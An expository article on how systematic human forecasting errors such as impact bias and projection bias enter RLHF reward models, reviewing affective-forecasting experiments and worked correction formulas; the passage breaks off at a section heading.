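# Correcting human forecasting biases inside learned value models

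## How value models learn from ratings of imagined futures

A value model is a function learned from data that scores outcomes by how good they are for people. To train an AI system with one, developers ask people to compare outcomes, fit the function to their answers, and then train the system to produce outcomes that score well. A value model trained on comparisons is usually called a reward model, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

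The system learns what people want from their ratings of imagined futures, so mistakes in the ratings become mistakes in the target. Many of these mistakes are slips, but others are systematic. Psychologists have long studied the systematic errors people make when they predict how they will feel about a future they have never experienced. People tend to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them (impact bias) and to assume that they will later want what they want now (projection bias). With a good enough account of these errors, a value model could in principle recover what people would want without them. Whether it could do so in practice depends on statistics as much as on psychology, and also on what counts as a mistake.

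### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In the standard set-up, a rater, the person whose judgments train the model, sees two outcomes and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They found that comparing outcomes was easier for people than scoring them in some domains, and that the model learned just as much from comparisons. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and typically took three to five seconds to answer.

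Nobody observes the value behind a choice. The method therefore gives each outcome a hidden score r, and makes the rater's chance of picking A over B depend on how far apart the two scores lie:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. With β = 1, a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the rater picks the option she values more. She chooses at random when β = 0, while a one-point lead gives 95% when β = 3. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts who will win.

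Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring scores from raters' choices. A neural network, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, scores both outcomes. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The training program adjusts the network until the total penalty stops falling. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "logistic regression on reward differences".

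The formula uses only the differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, points out that adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. They also have no natural unit, because doubling every score and halving β gives identical predictions. Both facts make it harder to correct the scores afterwards.

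The same textbook describes how the recipes have grown. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an openly published recipe, uses around a million preference pairs. Newer recipes devote more of the training to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Human preferences can't be checked this way, and the published recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 still ends with a stage that includes reward models for general preferences.

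In most of this work, raters judge something in front of them, such as a clip or a paragraph. Imagined futures are harder to rate because the rater reads or sees a description of a way of living and has to predict how good it would be to live that way. Asking is still worthwhile, because the alternative is to let the outcome happen first. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built for this reason. It synthesises hypothetical behaviour, including behaviour that the current reward model scores very low, and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral before any agent acts. In a navigation task, the finished model recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered one, while agents from the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. But the method assumes that the user knows the right labels,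 and these experiments used simulated users, whereas a person judging an unfamiliar life can only forecast how good it would be.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so they needed heuristics to choose among them. The field still faces this ambiguity.

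The method rests on the same formula as rating. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a person as choosing an option with score r from a set with probability proportional to e^(β·r). If the set contains two options, this is the logistic formula above. When someone walks across a room, the set contains every path she could have taken, and her actual path is evidence of how she values it compared with the others. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since she could have left it running. Jeon and colleagues interpret β by considering someone who settles for a result within some margin of the best. The formula is the description of her choices that adds the fewest further assumptions, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

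Switching from ratings to behaviour does not remove forecasting errors. People choose jobs and houses based on how they expect to feel in them, so an error in that expectation also affects their choice.

### Random slips and errors with a direction

The logistic formula treats a rater's choice of the worse option as a random error. These errors are most common when the two options are close, and with enough labels the model can learn the correct preference despite them. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make some errors when the difference is enormous. This addition also doesn't account for errors that consistently lean one way. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to β itself, arguing that a fixed value in effect assumes uniform random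 noise instead of systematic bias. Lowering β makes the modeled rater less reliable but can't represent a bias in a particular direction.

Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how intense or how lasting one's reaction to a future event will be. For example, a woman who is up for promotion expects to be delighted for years if she gets it. She is right that she will be pleased, but some months later her mood will depend mostly on other things. In the simplest model, her predicted reaction equals her actual reaction multiplied by an impact factor k, where k = 1 means no bias and a higher k means more exaggeration.

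Projection bias is the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present tastes. For example, someone who shops for the week while hungry buys more food than they will eat. They know they won't be this hungry all week, but they don't adjust for it enough. The projection parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that such a prediction wrongly gives to present tastes.

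When many raters share an error of this kind, collecting more ratings does not cancel it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate the effect for a related case, raters whose judgment shifts under stress. Suppose stress affects a fraction f of all labels and changes the probability of preferring one answer by δ. The average probability then shifts by f × δ, however many labels the developer collects. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47, and a reward model that fits this split exactly scores the favoured answer 0.12 points higher than the other.

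That error is small for one pair, but the AI system then trains on it. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's equations, an extra reward Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, an extra 0.12 points of reward more than triples the odds. They offer a hypothesis and a way to audit it, but their numbers are illustrative and they have not measured the shift in real raters. The point about averages applies to any error that consistently leans in one direction, including forecasting errors.

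A directional error is harmless if people exaggerate every reaction by the same factor k. All the gaps between scores grow by that factor, the ranking stays the same, and the data look exactly like those of a rater with a higher β. Uneven exaggeration can change the ranking. Suppose a bigger house would add 2 points to someone's life and a shorter commute would add 3. If she expects twice the actual benefit from the house but judges the commute correctly, she compares 4 with 3. With β = 1, she picks the house 73% of the time, whereas with accurate forecasts she would pick the commute 73% of the time. Adding a thousand raters with the same bias would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

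### Correction as inversion

The proposal to correct such errors starts with a model of them. If r(x) is the true value of an outcome x to a person, and s is her present state, such as hunger or good health, then her rating is g(r(x), x, s) plus some noise. The function g, called the bias model, describes how true values turn into distorted ratings. To correct the ratings, a developer would invert g by finding the values of r that would have produced those ratings after distortion. With comparisons, the developer would put the distorted values into the logistic formula in place of the true ones, and then solve for the true ones.

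Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of what a bias model adds. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes her mistakes are random noise can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the observer knows that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take, the first explanation is clearly the more sensible one.

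Dividing by k inverts impact bias. The house's score goes from 4 back to 2, the commute's stays at 3, and the ranking is correct. However, this correction depends on where zero is, and the scores have no fixed zero. Subtracting 10 from both distorted scores changes no predicted choice, but it turns them into −6 and −7. Dividing the first by 2 then gives −3 against −7, which wrongly ranks the house first again. The correction therefore needs an anchor, such as comparisons with a future in which nothing changes, whose score the developer can set to zero. It also needs a g that gives different values different scores. If a rater gives the lowest possible mark to every future that frightens her, no inversion can recover how she would have ranked them.

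### Three places to intervene

A developer worried about forecasting errors can change how raters give ratings, change the formula that links values to ratings, or give suspect ratings less weight.

Changing the elicitation means trying to get a better forecast from the rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people facing a novel scenario construct a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations are salient, and they recommend better elicitation design for such judgments. Imagined futures are very novel scenarios. A questionnaire might ask the rater to picture an ordinary day in the imagined future, or a developer might ask someone who already lives that way.

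Ghafouri and colleagues also propose distinguishing genuine preferences from artefacts by testing whether a person's answer stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and whether it predicts what the person does. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that inconsistency tended to go in one direction, and that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These tests would probably miss a consistent forecasting error. The woman who overrates her promotion may well overrate it again next month, however the question is worded, and she will work late to get it, as her rating predicts.

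Changing the formula means replacing its random-noise assumption with a bias model and leaving the ratings as they are. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overweight rewards that are close at hand. One of its examples is a smoker who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model may predict that behaviour well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. In one simulation, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The paper's model, which allows for temptation on the way to the café, gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café. This is a modest shift from three observations, and it grows if the modeller initially assumes that random error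 is less likely. The same method could use k or α in place of the discount rate.

Getting the formula right may bring a further gain. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, argue that the way people err carries information about what they want, which a correct model can use. They also find that an observer who wrongly assumes people are rational can do worse than one who keeps the initial guess.

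Changing the weights is easier for the developer because it needs no estimate of k. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate, for each comparison, how likely it is that a cognitive bias lies behind the rater's choice. As that estimate rises past a threshold, β for the comparison falls smoothly from near 1 towards 0, and a comparison with β near 0 barely affects the fit. The language model assesses the chosen answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the bias keeps her full influence. However, the method cannot work out what a biased rater would have said without the bias, and if nearly everyone overrates the house, little useful evidence remains once their comparisons are down-weighted. Horter and colleagues also worked with errors such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Such errors are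 easier to spot from outside than an exaggerated forecast of one's own happiness, because they can be checked against a correct answer.

### What a correction needs

Recovering true values from biased ratings requires a bias model, values for its parameters, and a standard for what counts as the true value. One way to estimate the parameters is to ask people how they expect to feel and later ask how they do feel. The ratio of the two answers measures an error in value only if the rating should have tracked the later feeling. If the standard is instead what the person would choose after long reflection, the same data could give a different correction.

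Christiano describes this problem in terms of prediction in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum about inferring goals from unlimited data. A perfectly accurate model of human behaviour yields a perfect imitation of it, mistakes included. To do better than the person, an AI system needs a way to tell which decisions were mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't provide one. The system also needs a normative assumption about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error.

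This creates a problem of identifiability, because even plentiful data may not single out one answer. A rating of 4 for the house fits a true value of 2 with k = 2 and a true value of 4 with k = 1 equally well. Shah and colleagues describe the general problem using a planner, the function that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including any errors. If the planner can be any function, every reward function fits the behaviour.

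The other difficulty is miscorrection, a correction that moves a rating further from what the person values. It can come from misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed bias model and how people judge. For example, applying k = 2 to someone who forecasts accurately halves the estimate of a real harm. Miscorrection can also come from treating a value as an error. A woman who rates a future without her native language as terrible may correctly foresee that she would adapt and still mind the loss.

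Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override what people explicitly said risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for probability puzzles, where the right answer can be calculated. It is much weaker for the woman and her language, because an experiment could show that she would feel better than her rating suggests without showing that the rating was wrong.

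## Experiments comparing predicted and actual feelings

Dividing a rating by k corrects it only if someone knows k. Research on affective forecasting, people's predictions of their own feelings, is the natural place to look for it. Psychologists ask people how they will feel after an event, then compare the answers with how they feel afterward. A value model has to score many outcomes that no psychologist has studied, so it matters a great deal whether the error has the same size and direction across events.

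### Two ways to measure the error

Some researchers ask people to forecast how they will feel about an event, then ask the same people how they feel after it happens. Comparing each person's two answers shows how far off the forecast was, and whether the people who expected the strongest reactions also had them. This design works only for events that researchers can anticipate, and making a forecast may influence the later answer.

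Other researchers compare one group's forecasts with another group's reports of what they felt. This lets them study rare events and long delays without waiting years for a result. However, the groups may differ in more than their experience. People who have divorced, for example, are not a random sample of married people. Randomly assigning people to forecast an event or experience it removes this problem, but researchers can do that only with small events, such as reading a sad story.

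The best-known studies in *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared some people's predictions with other people's reported feelings. In a survey at the University of Texas, students rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a breakup rated themselves at 5.27 and predicted 3.89 for two months after one. Students whose relationship had ended within the past two months reported 5.42, slightly above the first group's current rating. Single students accurately predicted how happy a new relationship would make them. They expected 5.79 after six months, and students in relationships reported 5.91 if the relationship was recent and 5.71 if it was older.

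Gilbert and colleagues point out a weakness in the breakup result: the forecasters may have pictured a partner leaving them, while many of the people who had been through a breakup had ended the relationship themselves. They therefore studied tenure, the permanent post that virtually every assistant professor wants. Thirty-three assistant professors predicted how happy they would be with and without tenure, and 67 former assistant professors reported how happy they were. For the first five years, the forecasters expected 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it. People who had received tenure in the past five years reported 5.24, and those who had been refused it in that period reported 4.71, though this second figure is rough because it comes from only seven people. For years six to ten, the forecasts of 5.65 with tenure and 4.97 without it were much closer to the reported 5.82 and 5.23.

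### Kidney failure, imagined and lived

People who rate imagined futures will often have to judge illnesses they have never had. In 1978, Sackett and Torrance found that dialysis patients, whose blood a machine must filter several times a week, rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed it would be 0.39. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) investigated the cause of this gap. Healthy people might be wrong about dialysis, but patients might also exaggerate how well they are doing, perhaps for the sake of the people who look after them, or remember their good hours better than their bad ones.

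To avoid relying on memory, Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, sex and race. For a week, the devices beeped at random moments and prompted users to rate their current mood on a scale from −2 to 2. The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy group 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the healthy group imagined life on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38, expecting to feel bad more than good, although the patients mostly felt good.

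The patients' recollections matched their measured moods, which counts against the idea that they exaggerate. Riis and colleagues could not rule out that illness changes how people use the scale, with a patient calling "very pleasant" what a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". They doubt that it does, because in related work the gap persisted, and even grew, on scales with better-defined steps.

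The patients also overestimated how good they would feel if they had never been ill. They predicted an average mood of 1.16, well above that of the healthy group. This limits the value of asking people who already live a certain way. Dialysis patients can accurately report what their life feels like, but they would still exaggerate how much better a healthy life feels.

In *Mispredicting and misremembering* (2008), Smith, Jepson and colleagues followed the same patients before and after a kidney transplant, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. The patients' quality of life improved after the operation, but by less than they had predicted, even though they knew kidney failure firsthand.

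### Two causes that call for different corrections

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of errors in predicting feelings, including imagining the wrong event and not allowing enough for the passage of time. Two of the six, focalism and immune neglect, show why a correction should account for the cause of an error.

Focalism is the tendency to think about a future event and forget everything else that will be going on. A professor imagining the year after a refusal pictures the refusal and leaves out her children and her other projects. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which college football fans overestimated how much a game would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about it. The error shrank when the fans first considered what else they would be doing.

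If focalism is the cause, the correction depends on how much attention the event will get. Suppose a refusal lowers someone's mood by 3 points while she thinks about it and has no effect otherwise. If she thinks about it a tenth of the time, her average mood falls by 0.3 points. If she forecasts a fall of 3 points, she overestimates it by a factor of 10, so her k is 10. If she thought about it half the time, her k would be 2. The same reasoning applies to good news.

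Immune neglect is the failure to foresee how well one will rationalise away distress. People find reasons why the job was wrong for them or the marriage was doomed, and they do this best when they don't notice they are doing it. Gilbert and colleagues call this the psychological immune system. It repairs bad moods but has little effect on good ones, so a correction for immune neglect should shrink only forecasts of bad outcomes, and only those outcomes that people can explain away. These can't be identified from the forecasts alone, because Gilbert and colleagues found that people predicted equally lasting distress whether or not the situation left them room to rationalise.

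The choice between these corrections can change a decision. Suppose a woman is considering a risky job that is equally likely to end in promotion, which she rates at +4, or dismissal, which she rates at −4. She rates her present job at 0, and the risky job also averages 0. Halving both ratings to correct for focalism keeps the average at 0. Halving only the negative rating to correct for immune neglect raises it to +1, so a system trained on the corrected ratings would recommend the risky job.

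The evidence doesn't support either immune neglect or focalism as the only cause. The student survey fits immune neglect, since students made a large error about breakups and none about new relationships. The transplant result doesn't fit it, because the patients overestimated the effect of good news. Focalism could explain this overestimate, but Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies of health conditions in which a version of focalism was the less plausible explanation.

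### How much of the error comes from the question

In most of these experiments, researchers ask people how happy they are, or will be, in general. Levine and colleagues argue that this wording produces part of the error. For example, a researcher asks a voter to imagine that her candidate has won, and then asks how happy she will be in general. Having just pictured the victory, she takes the question to be about the victory. After the election, the researcher asks how happy she is in general without mentioning the election, and she answers about her life, so the two answers can differ even if both are right.

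They tested this with 394 students around the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, half the students predicted how happy they would be in general if Barack Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would be about his winning. The wording hardly affected the forecasts. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 for the general question and 7.50 for the specific one. In a follow-up, at least three quarters of the students given a general question said they had understood it to be about the election.

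The size of the measured error depended heavily on how the later question was worded. Levine and colleagues measure the error with Hedges's g, the gap between predicted and actual feelings in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. When people were later asked about their happiness in general, supporters of John McCain, who lost, had overestimated their unhappiness by 1.44, and Obama's supporters had overestimated their happiness by 0.48. When they were asked about their feelings about the election result, the McCain supporters' error was 0.05, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted, by 0.17.

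A second experiment showed that wording explains much of the error but probably not all of it. Students who went on to get a disappointing exam grade had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 and later reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Another group first answered two extra questions, which made it clear that the happiness question wasn't only about the grade. Their error was 0.63 points.

Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants and found an overall error of 0.55. When researchers asked after a delay, the error was 0.80 for general feelings and 0.37 for feelings about the event. When they asked straight after the event, it was 0.16 for general feelings and −0.01 for feelings about the event. Only the 0.80 error differed reliably from zero. That category includes a 2008 study by D. Smith and colleagues, apparently the transplant study, with an error of 0.84.

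Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, object that this meta-analysis left out many studies that contradict it, used a faulty classification, pooled conditions designed to produce opposite effects, and miscoded some results. When they exclude conditions meant to reduce the error, the error for feelings about the event after a delay rises from 0.37 to 0.53. For feelings about the event immediately afterwards, they get 0.50 instead of −0.01, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. They also doubt that the misreading is separate from focalism, since someone who expects an event to dominate her life will naturally read the question as being about that event.

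One objection to the meta-analysis is that it treated answers given two minutes after an event as delayed, although people are surely still thinking about the event then. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) answered with an experiment in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. Some people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Others read the article itself. Those who rated their feelings immediately felt nearly as bad as predicted, and the error of 0.29 could be due to chance. The error was 0.74 when the rating came after a few questions about how well written the article was, and 1.06 when it came after a two-minute neutral video.

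On focalism, they report that students who considered the election more important were not detectably more likely to misread the question. They also note that the two categories Wilson and Gilbert recalculated contain only seven studies each, so a few coding decisions can change the averages a lot.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood some time later. They disagree about whether people also misjudge their feelings about the event itself. On that point, the election and exam experiments are better evidence than either side's sorting of old studies, because they vary the question and keep the event the same. But many individual predictions can be wrong even when the average is accurate. The correlation between students' predicted and actual feelings about their exam grade was only 0.31.

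The wording argument changes the problem for a value model but does not remove it. A rater who reads about a future on dialysis probably does what the students did and rates how she would feel when thinking about dialysis. Her answer may be accurate and still overstate the effect on her average day. If the developer wants to know about the average day, asking a clearer question works better than dividing by k. Whether the average day should be the standard is a separate question. Levine and colleagues point out that parents who lost a child years ago may feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think about it, and that this is no reason to take fewer precautions.

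### Errors that change size and direction

People sometimes err in the opposite direction. In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021), 295 people each chose an event from their own calendar that was four weeks away and almost certain to happen, such as a grandson's first birthday or having to tell relatives about a bad diagnosis. They predicted, and later reported, their feelings about the event itself on a scale from 1 to 10. They predicted 5.72 and reported 6.51 for unpleasant events, and predicted 8.01 and reported 8.29 for pleasant ones.

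These people felt better than they had expected after both pleasant and unpleasant events, which k cannot describe. A k above 1 makes good forecasts too good and bad forecasts too bad, but here both were too low. Predictions were too low by 0.79 for unpleasant events and 0.29 for pleasant ones, so a comparison between the two would be off by half a point. If both had been too low by the same amount, the error would not affect a reward model, which uses only the differences between scores.

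People seem to predict their everyday feelings fairly well. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) followed 209 adults for a week. Each evening, participants predicted the next day's feelings on scales from 0 to 100, and during the day they rated their feelings up to nine times. They overestimated positive feelings by about 3 points and negative feelings by about 6. When Moeck and colleagues compared the forecasts with participants' end-of-day summaries instead, the error for negative feelings disappeared.

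The error was larger over longer periods. Forecasts of negative feelings for the whole week were 16 points higher than the average of the ratings people made during the week, and 8 points higher than their summaries at the end. The forecasts can also be compared as ratios, because 0 on this scale means "not at all". The weekly forecasts of negative feelings were 1.7 times the level people reported in the moment, and the daily forecasts were 1.2 times that level. The daily forecasts were about equal to the evening summaries, with a ratio of 1.0.

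Participants were also good at telling better days from worse ones, which is closer to what a reward model learns from comparisons. When someone forecast 10 points more positive feeling than was usual for them, they felt about 2.6 points more than usual the next day. Random error in the forecasts would flatten this relationship even if nobody exaggerated, so setting k to nearly 4 and dividing by it would treat that error as bias.

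The size of the error also depends on the emotion. In a second study by Moeck and colleagues, 69 people each morning named the event they were least looking forward to. They slightly overestimated their negative feelings about it and slightly underestimated their positive ones. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice the average for negative feelings, while predictions of sadness and disgust showed no detectable error.

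Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, found similar variety in studies from the past few years. Most found that people overestimated negative feelings, but for positive feelings, overestimates and underestimates were about equally common. Runners, for example, expected to feel more nervous and frustrated in a race than they did, and less confident and proud. Patel and Urry also found very little research on quiet feelings such as contentment and calm, which would presumably make up much of ordinary life in any imagined future.

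In *Divergent directions of bias* (2026), younger adults overestimated their future feelings and older adults underestimated theirs. *Affective forecasting dynamics as an early intervention target in depression* (2026) reports that earlier experiments consistently found no optimistic prediction bias in people with depression. Different groups of raters could therefore need different corrections for the same outcome.

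One result suggests that measurements of forecasting errors on familiar events might carry over to unfamiliar ones. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot imagine the value of a transformative experience, one that teaches them something they could learn in no other way and also changes what they care about. Her standard example is becoming a parent. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this claim by re-sorting the studies in the 2012 meta-analysis according to whether the experience was transformative. The average error was 0.71 for transformative experiences and 0.70 for others, but only four studies counted as transformative, against 44 that did not. Mathony and Messerli also ignored the direction of each error so that opposite errors would not cancel out, but a correction needs the direction as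 well as the size.

### What this means for a single k

Hedges's g cannot replace k, because g measures a difference and k is a ratio. A predicted effect of 4 standard deviations and an actual effect of 3.2 give a g of 0.8 and a k of 1.25. A predicted effect of 1 and an actual effect of 0.2 give the same g but a k of 5. The k values in the table are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

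| Event and measure | Source | Predicted effect | Actual effect | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting tenure instead of a refusal, years 1–5 | Gilbert and colleagues | 2.48 | 0.53 | 4.7 |
| Getting tenure instead of a refusal, years 6–10 | Gilbert and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Breakup, after two months | Gilbert and colleagues | −1.38 | +0.15 | opposite signs |
| New relationship | Gilbert and colleagues | +0.62 | +0.54 to +0.74 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
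| Dialysis, quality of life (full health = 1) | Riis and colleagues, citing Sackett and Torrance | −0.61 | −0.44 | 1.4 |
| Dialysis, mood | Riis and colleagues | −1.05 | −0.13 | 8 |
| Better grade than expected instead of a worse one, general happiness | Levine and colleagues | 3.85 | 0.19 | 20 |
| Better grade than expected instead of a worse one, feelings about the grade | Levine and colleagues | 2.99 | 3.74 | 0.8 |

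Some of this spread comes from dividing by small, uncertain numbers. Based on Gilbert and colleagues' statistical test, the actual effect of tenure in the first five years could plausibly be between −0.7 and 1.7 points. That range allows any k above about 1.4, and it also includes zero effect, which would leave k undefined. But some of the spread is real. The grade's actual effect on general happiness could plausibly be as large as 1.3 points, which would still give a k of about 3, compared with 0.8 for feelings about the grade.

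Dividing all scores by the same positive k, however precisely estimated, keeps their order, so it would not correct a wrong ranking. If a rater overrates the bigger house, scoring it 4 and the shorter commute 3, dividing both scores by 2 gives 2 and 1.5, and the house still ranks first.

When a developer combines forecasts with reports from people who already live with an outcome, only the forecasts need shrinking, so the value of k could change how the outcomes rank. Suppose healthy raters forecast a loss of 4 points from dialysis, and commuters report a loss of 2 points from a long commute. Dividing the forecast by the k of 1.4 from the quality-of-life ratings gives a loss of 2.9 points, which ranks dialysis as worse than the commute, but dividing it by the k of 8 from the mood ratings gives a loss of 0.5 points, which ranks dialysis as better.

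To repair a ranking, k must vary with the event, the delay, the feeling and the rater. The experiments offer some guidance, since people tend to exaggerate how much a bad event will affect their general mood later on but are often close to right about their feelings towards the event itself. However, each distinction adds another number to estimate, which requires reports from people who have lived through the outcome. For an outcome nobody has lived through, a developer would have to borrow k from other events, and the table gives little reason to expect it to transfer.

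## Projection bias measured in real choices

An impact factor k measures how much people exaggerated the impact of one event, but it is little help in predicting the error for the next. Projection bias is easier to express as a formula because the error depends on the rater's state when she answers. A developer can record that state, or vary it by asking again at another time of day.

### A forecast between present and future tastes

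Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, put the hungry shopper's mistake into a formula. She allows for some of the coming change in her appetite but not all of it, so her forecast lies somewhere between her future tastes and her present ones:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here c is the thing she will consume, s is her state when she consumes it, and s′ is her state when she makes the forecast. The utility u(c, s) is how good c is for her in state s. The projection parameter α is the weight on her present tastes. At 0 her forecast is right, and at 1 she expects to want later whatever she wants now.

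Loewenstein and colleagues let consumption, c, be any experience that affects well-being, including an illness, and the state, s, be anything that changes how good that experience is. For dialysis, c is being on dialysis and s is how accustomed the patient is to it. Under projection bias, healthy people who imagine dialysis judge it partly as a new patient would, so projection bias could be one cause of impact bias.

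Schilbach (2020), in the MIT lecture course *Psychology and Economics*, gives the example of someone who would pay $5 for a burger when hungry and $1 when full. She is full now and will be hungry tonight, and her α, the weight she puts on her current tastes, is 3/4. She therefore predicts that she would pay $2 for a burger tonight (1/4 × $5 + 3/4 × $1).

Rearranging the formula recovers her future taste from her answer:

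u(c, s) = (forecast − α × u(c, s′)) / (1 − α)

For the burger, this gives (2 − 0.75 × 1) / 0.25 = $5. The developer needs to know her forecast, her α and how much she would enjoy the burger now.

This correction can repair a wrong ranking even with a single α, which dividing every score by the same k cannot do. Suppose she would pay $3 for a magazine whether or not she is hungry. Her forecasts rank the magazine, at $3, above the burger, at $2. The correction subtracts her present taste for each item separately, so the magazine stays at $3 while the burger rises to $5 and ranks first. The scores' lack of a fixed zero doesn't affect the ranking, because adding a constant to all her forecasts raises every corrected score by the same amount.

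The correction magnifies random errors because it divides by 1 − α. When α is 3/4, a 50-cent error in her answer changes the corrected price by $2. If α is 1, her forecast reflects only her present tastes, so no formula can recover her future tastes from it.

### Estimating α from snack choices

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. The experimenters told each person whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. The table gives the share of each group of 50 who chose an unhealthy snack.

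| | Hungry at delivery | Full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Both rows fall from left to right, so people allowed for their future hunger. But their present hunger also affected their choices, although it would have passed by the time the snack arrived.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest reading the two groups whose state would not change as showing true preferences. On that reading, 78% of people want an unhealthy snack when hungry and 26% when full, a difference of 52 percentage points. Treating these shares as if they were utilities, which is a simplification, gives a value of α for each of the other groups:

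- People who were full and would be hungry should have reached 78% but stopped at 56%. They fell short by 22 of the 52 points, so α is 0.42.
- People who were hungry and would be full should have come down to 26% but stopped at 42%. They fell short by 16 of the 52 points, so α is 0.31.

The mean is 0.365. Putting it into the rearranged formula gives:

- hungry now, full later: (42 − 0.365 × 78) / 0.635 ≈ 21%, against a target of 26%
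- full now, hungry later: (56 − 0.365 × 26) / 0.635 ≈ 73%, against a target of 78%

The correction cuts errors of 16 and 22 points to about 5 points each. This is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test, because α and the targets come from the same four percentages.

Treating shares as utilities causes little error here. The logistic formula used for reward models can convert each share into the score difference that would produce it. On that scale, α is 0.44 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, and the corrected shares are 74% and 22%. This calculation still assumes that everyone in the experiment had the same tastes.

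Sample size is a bigger worry. With 50 people in each group, either value of α could be wrong by about 0.3, so the difference between them may be chance. Read and van Leeuwen tested statistically whether the bias was stronger in one direction and found no sign that it was. Their paper also has a small inconsistency, because the group sizes in one table imply 44% and 54% instead of 42% and 56%. Those figures would raise α to 0.35 and 0.46 but leave the corrected shares at about 21% and 73%.

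Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment with coffee mugs that gives similar numbers in dollars. People who had just received a mug asked $6.37 on average, while people without one offered $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price and earned a reward for accuracy. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses lie between the two real prices, as the formula predicts, and imply an α of 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers. However, the participants were predicting strangers' prices, whereas a rater has to predict her own later tastes.

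### Why one present state is not enough

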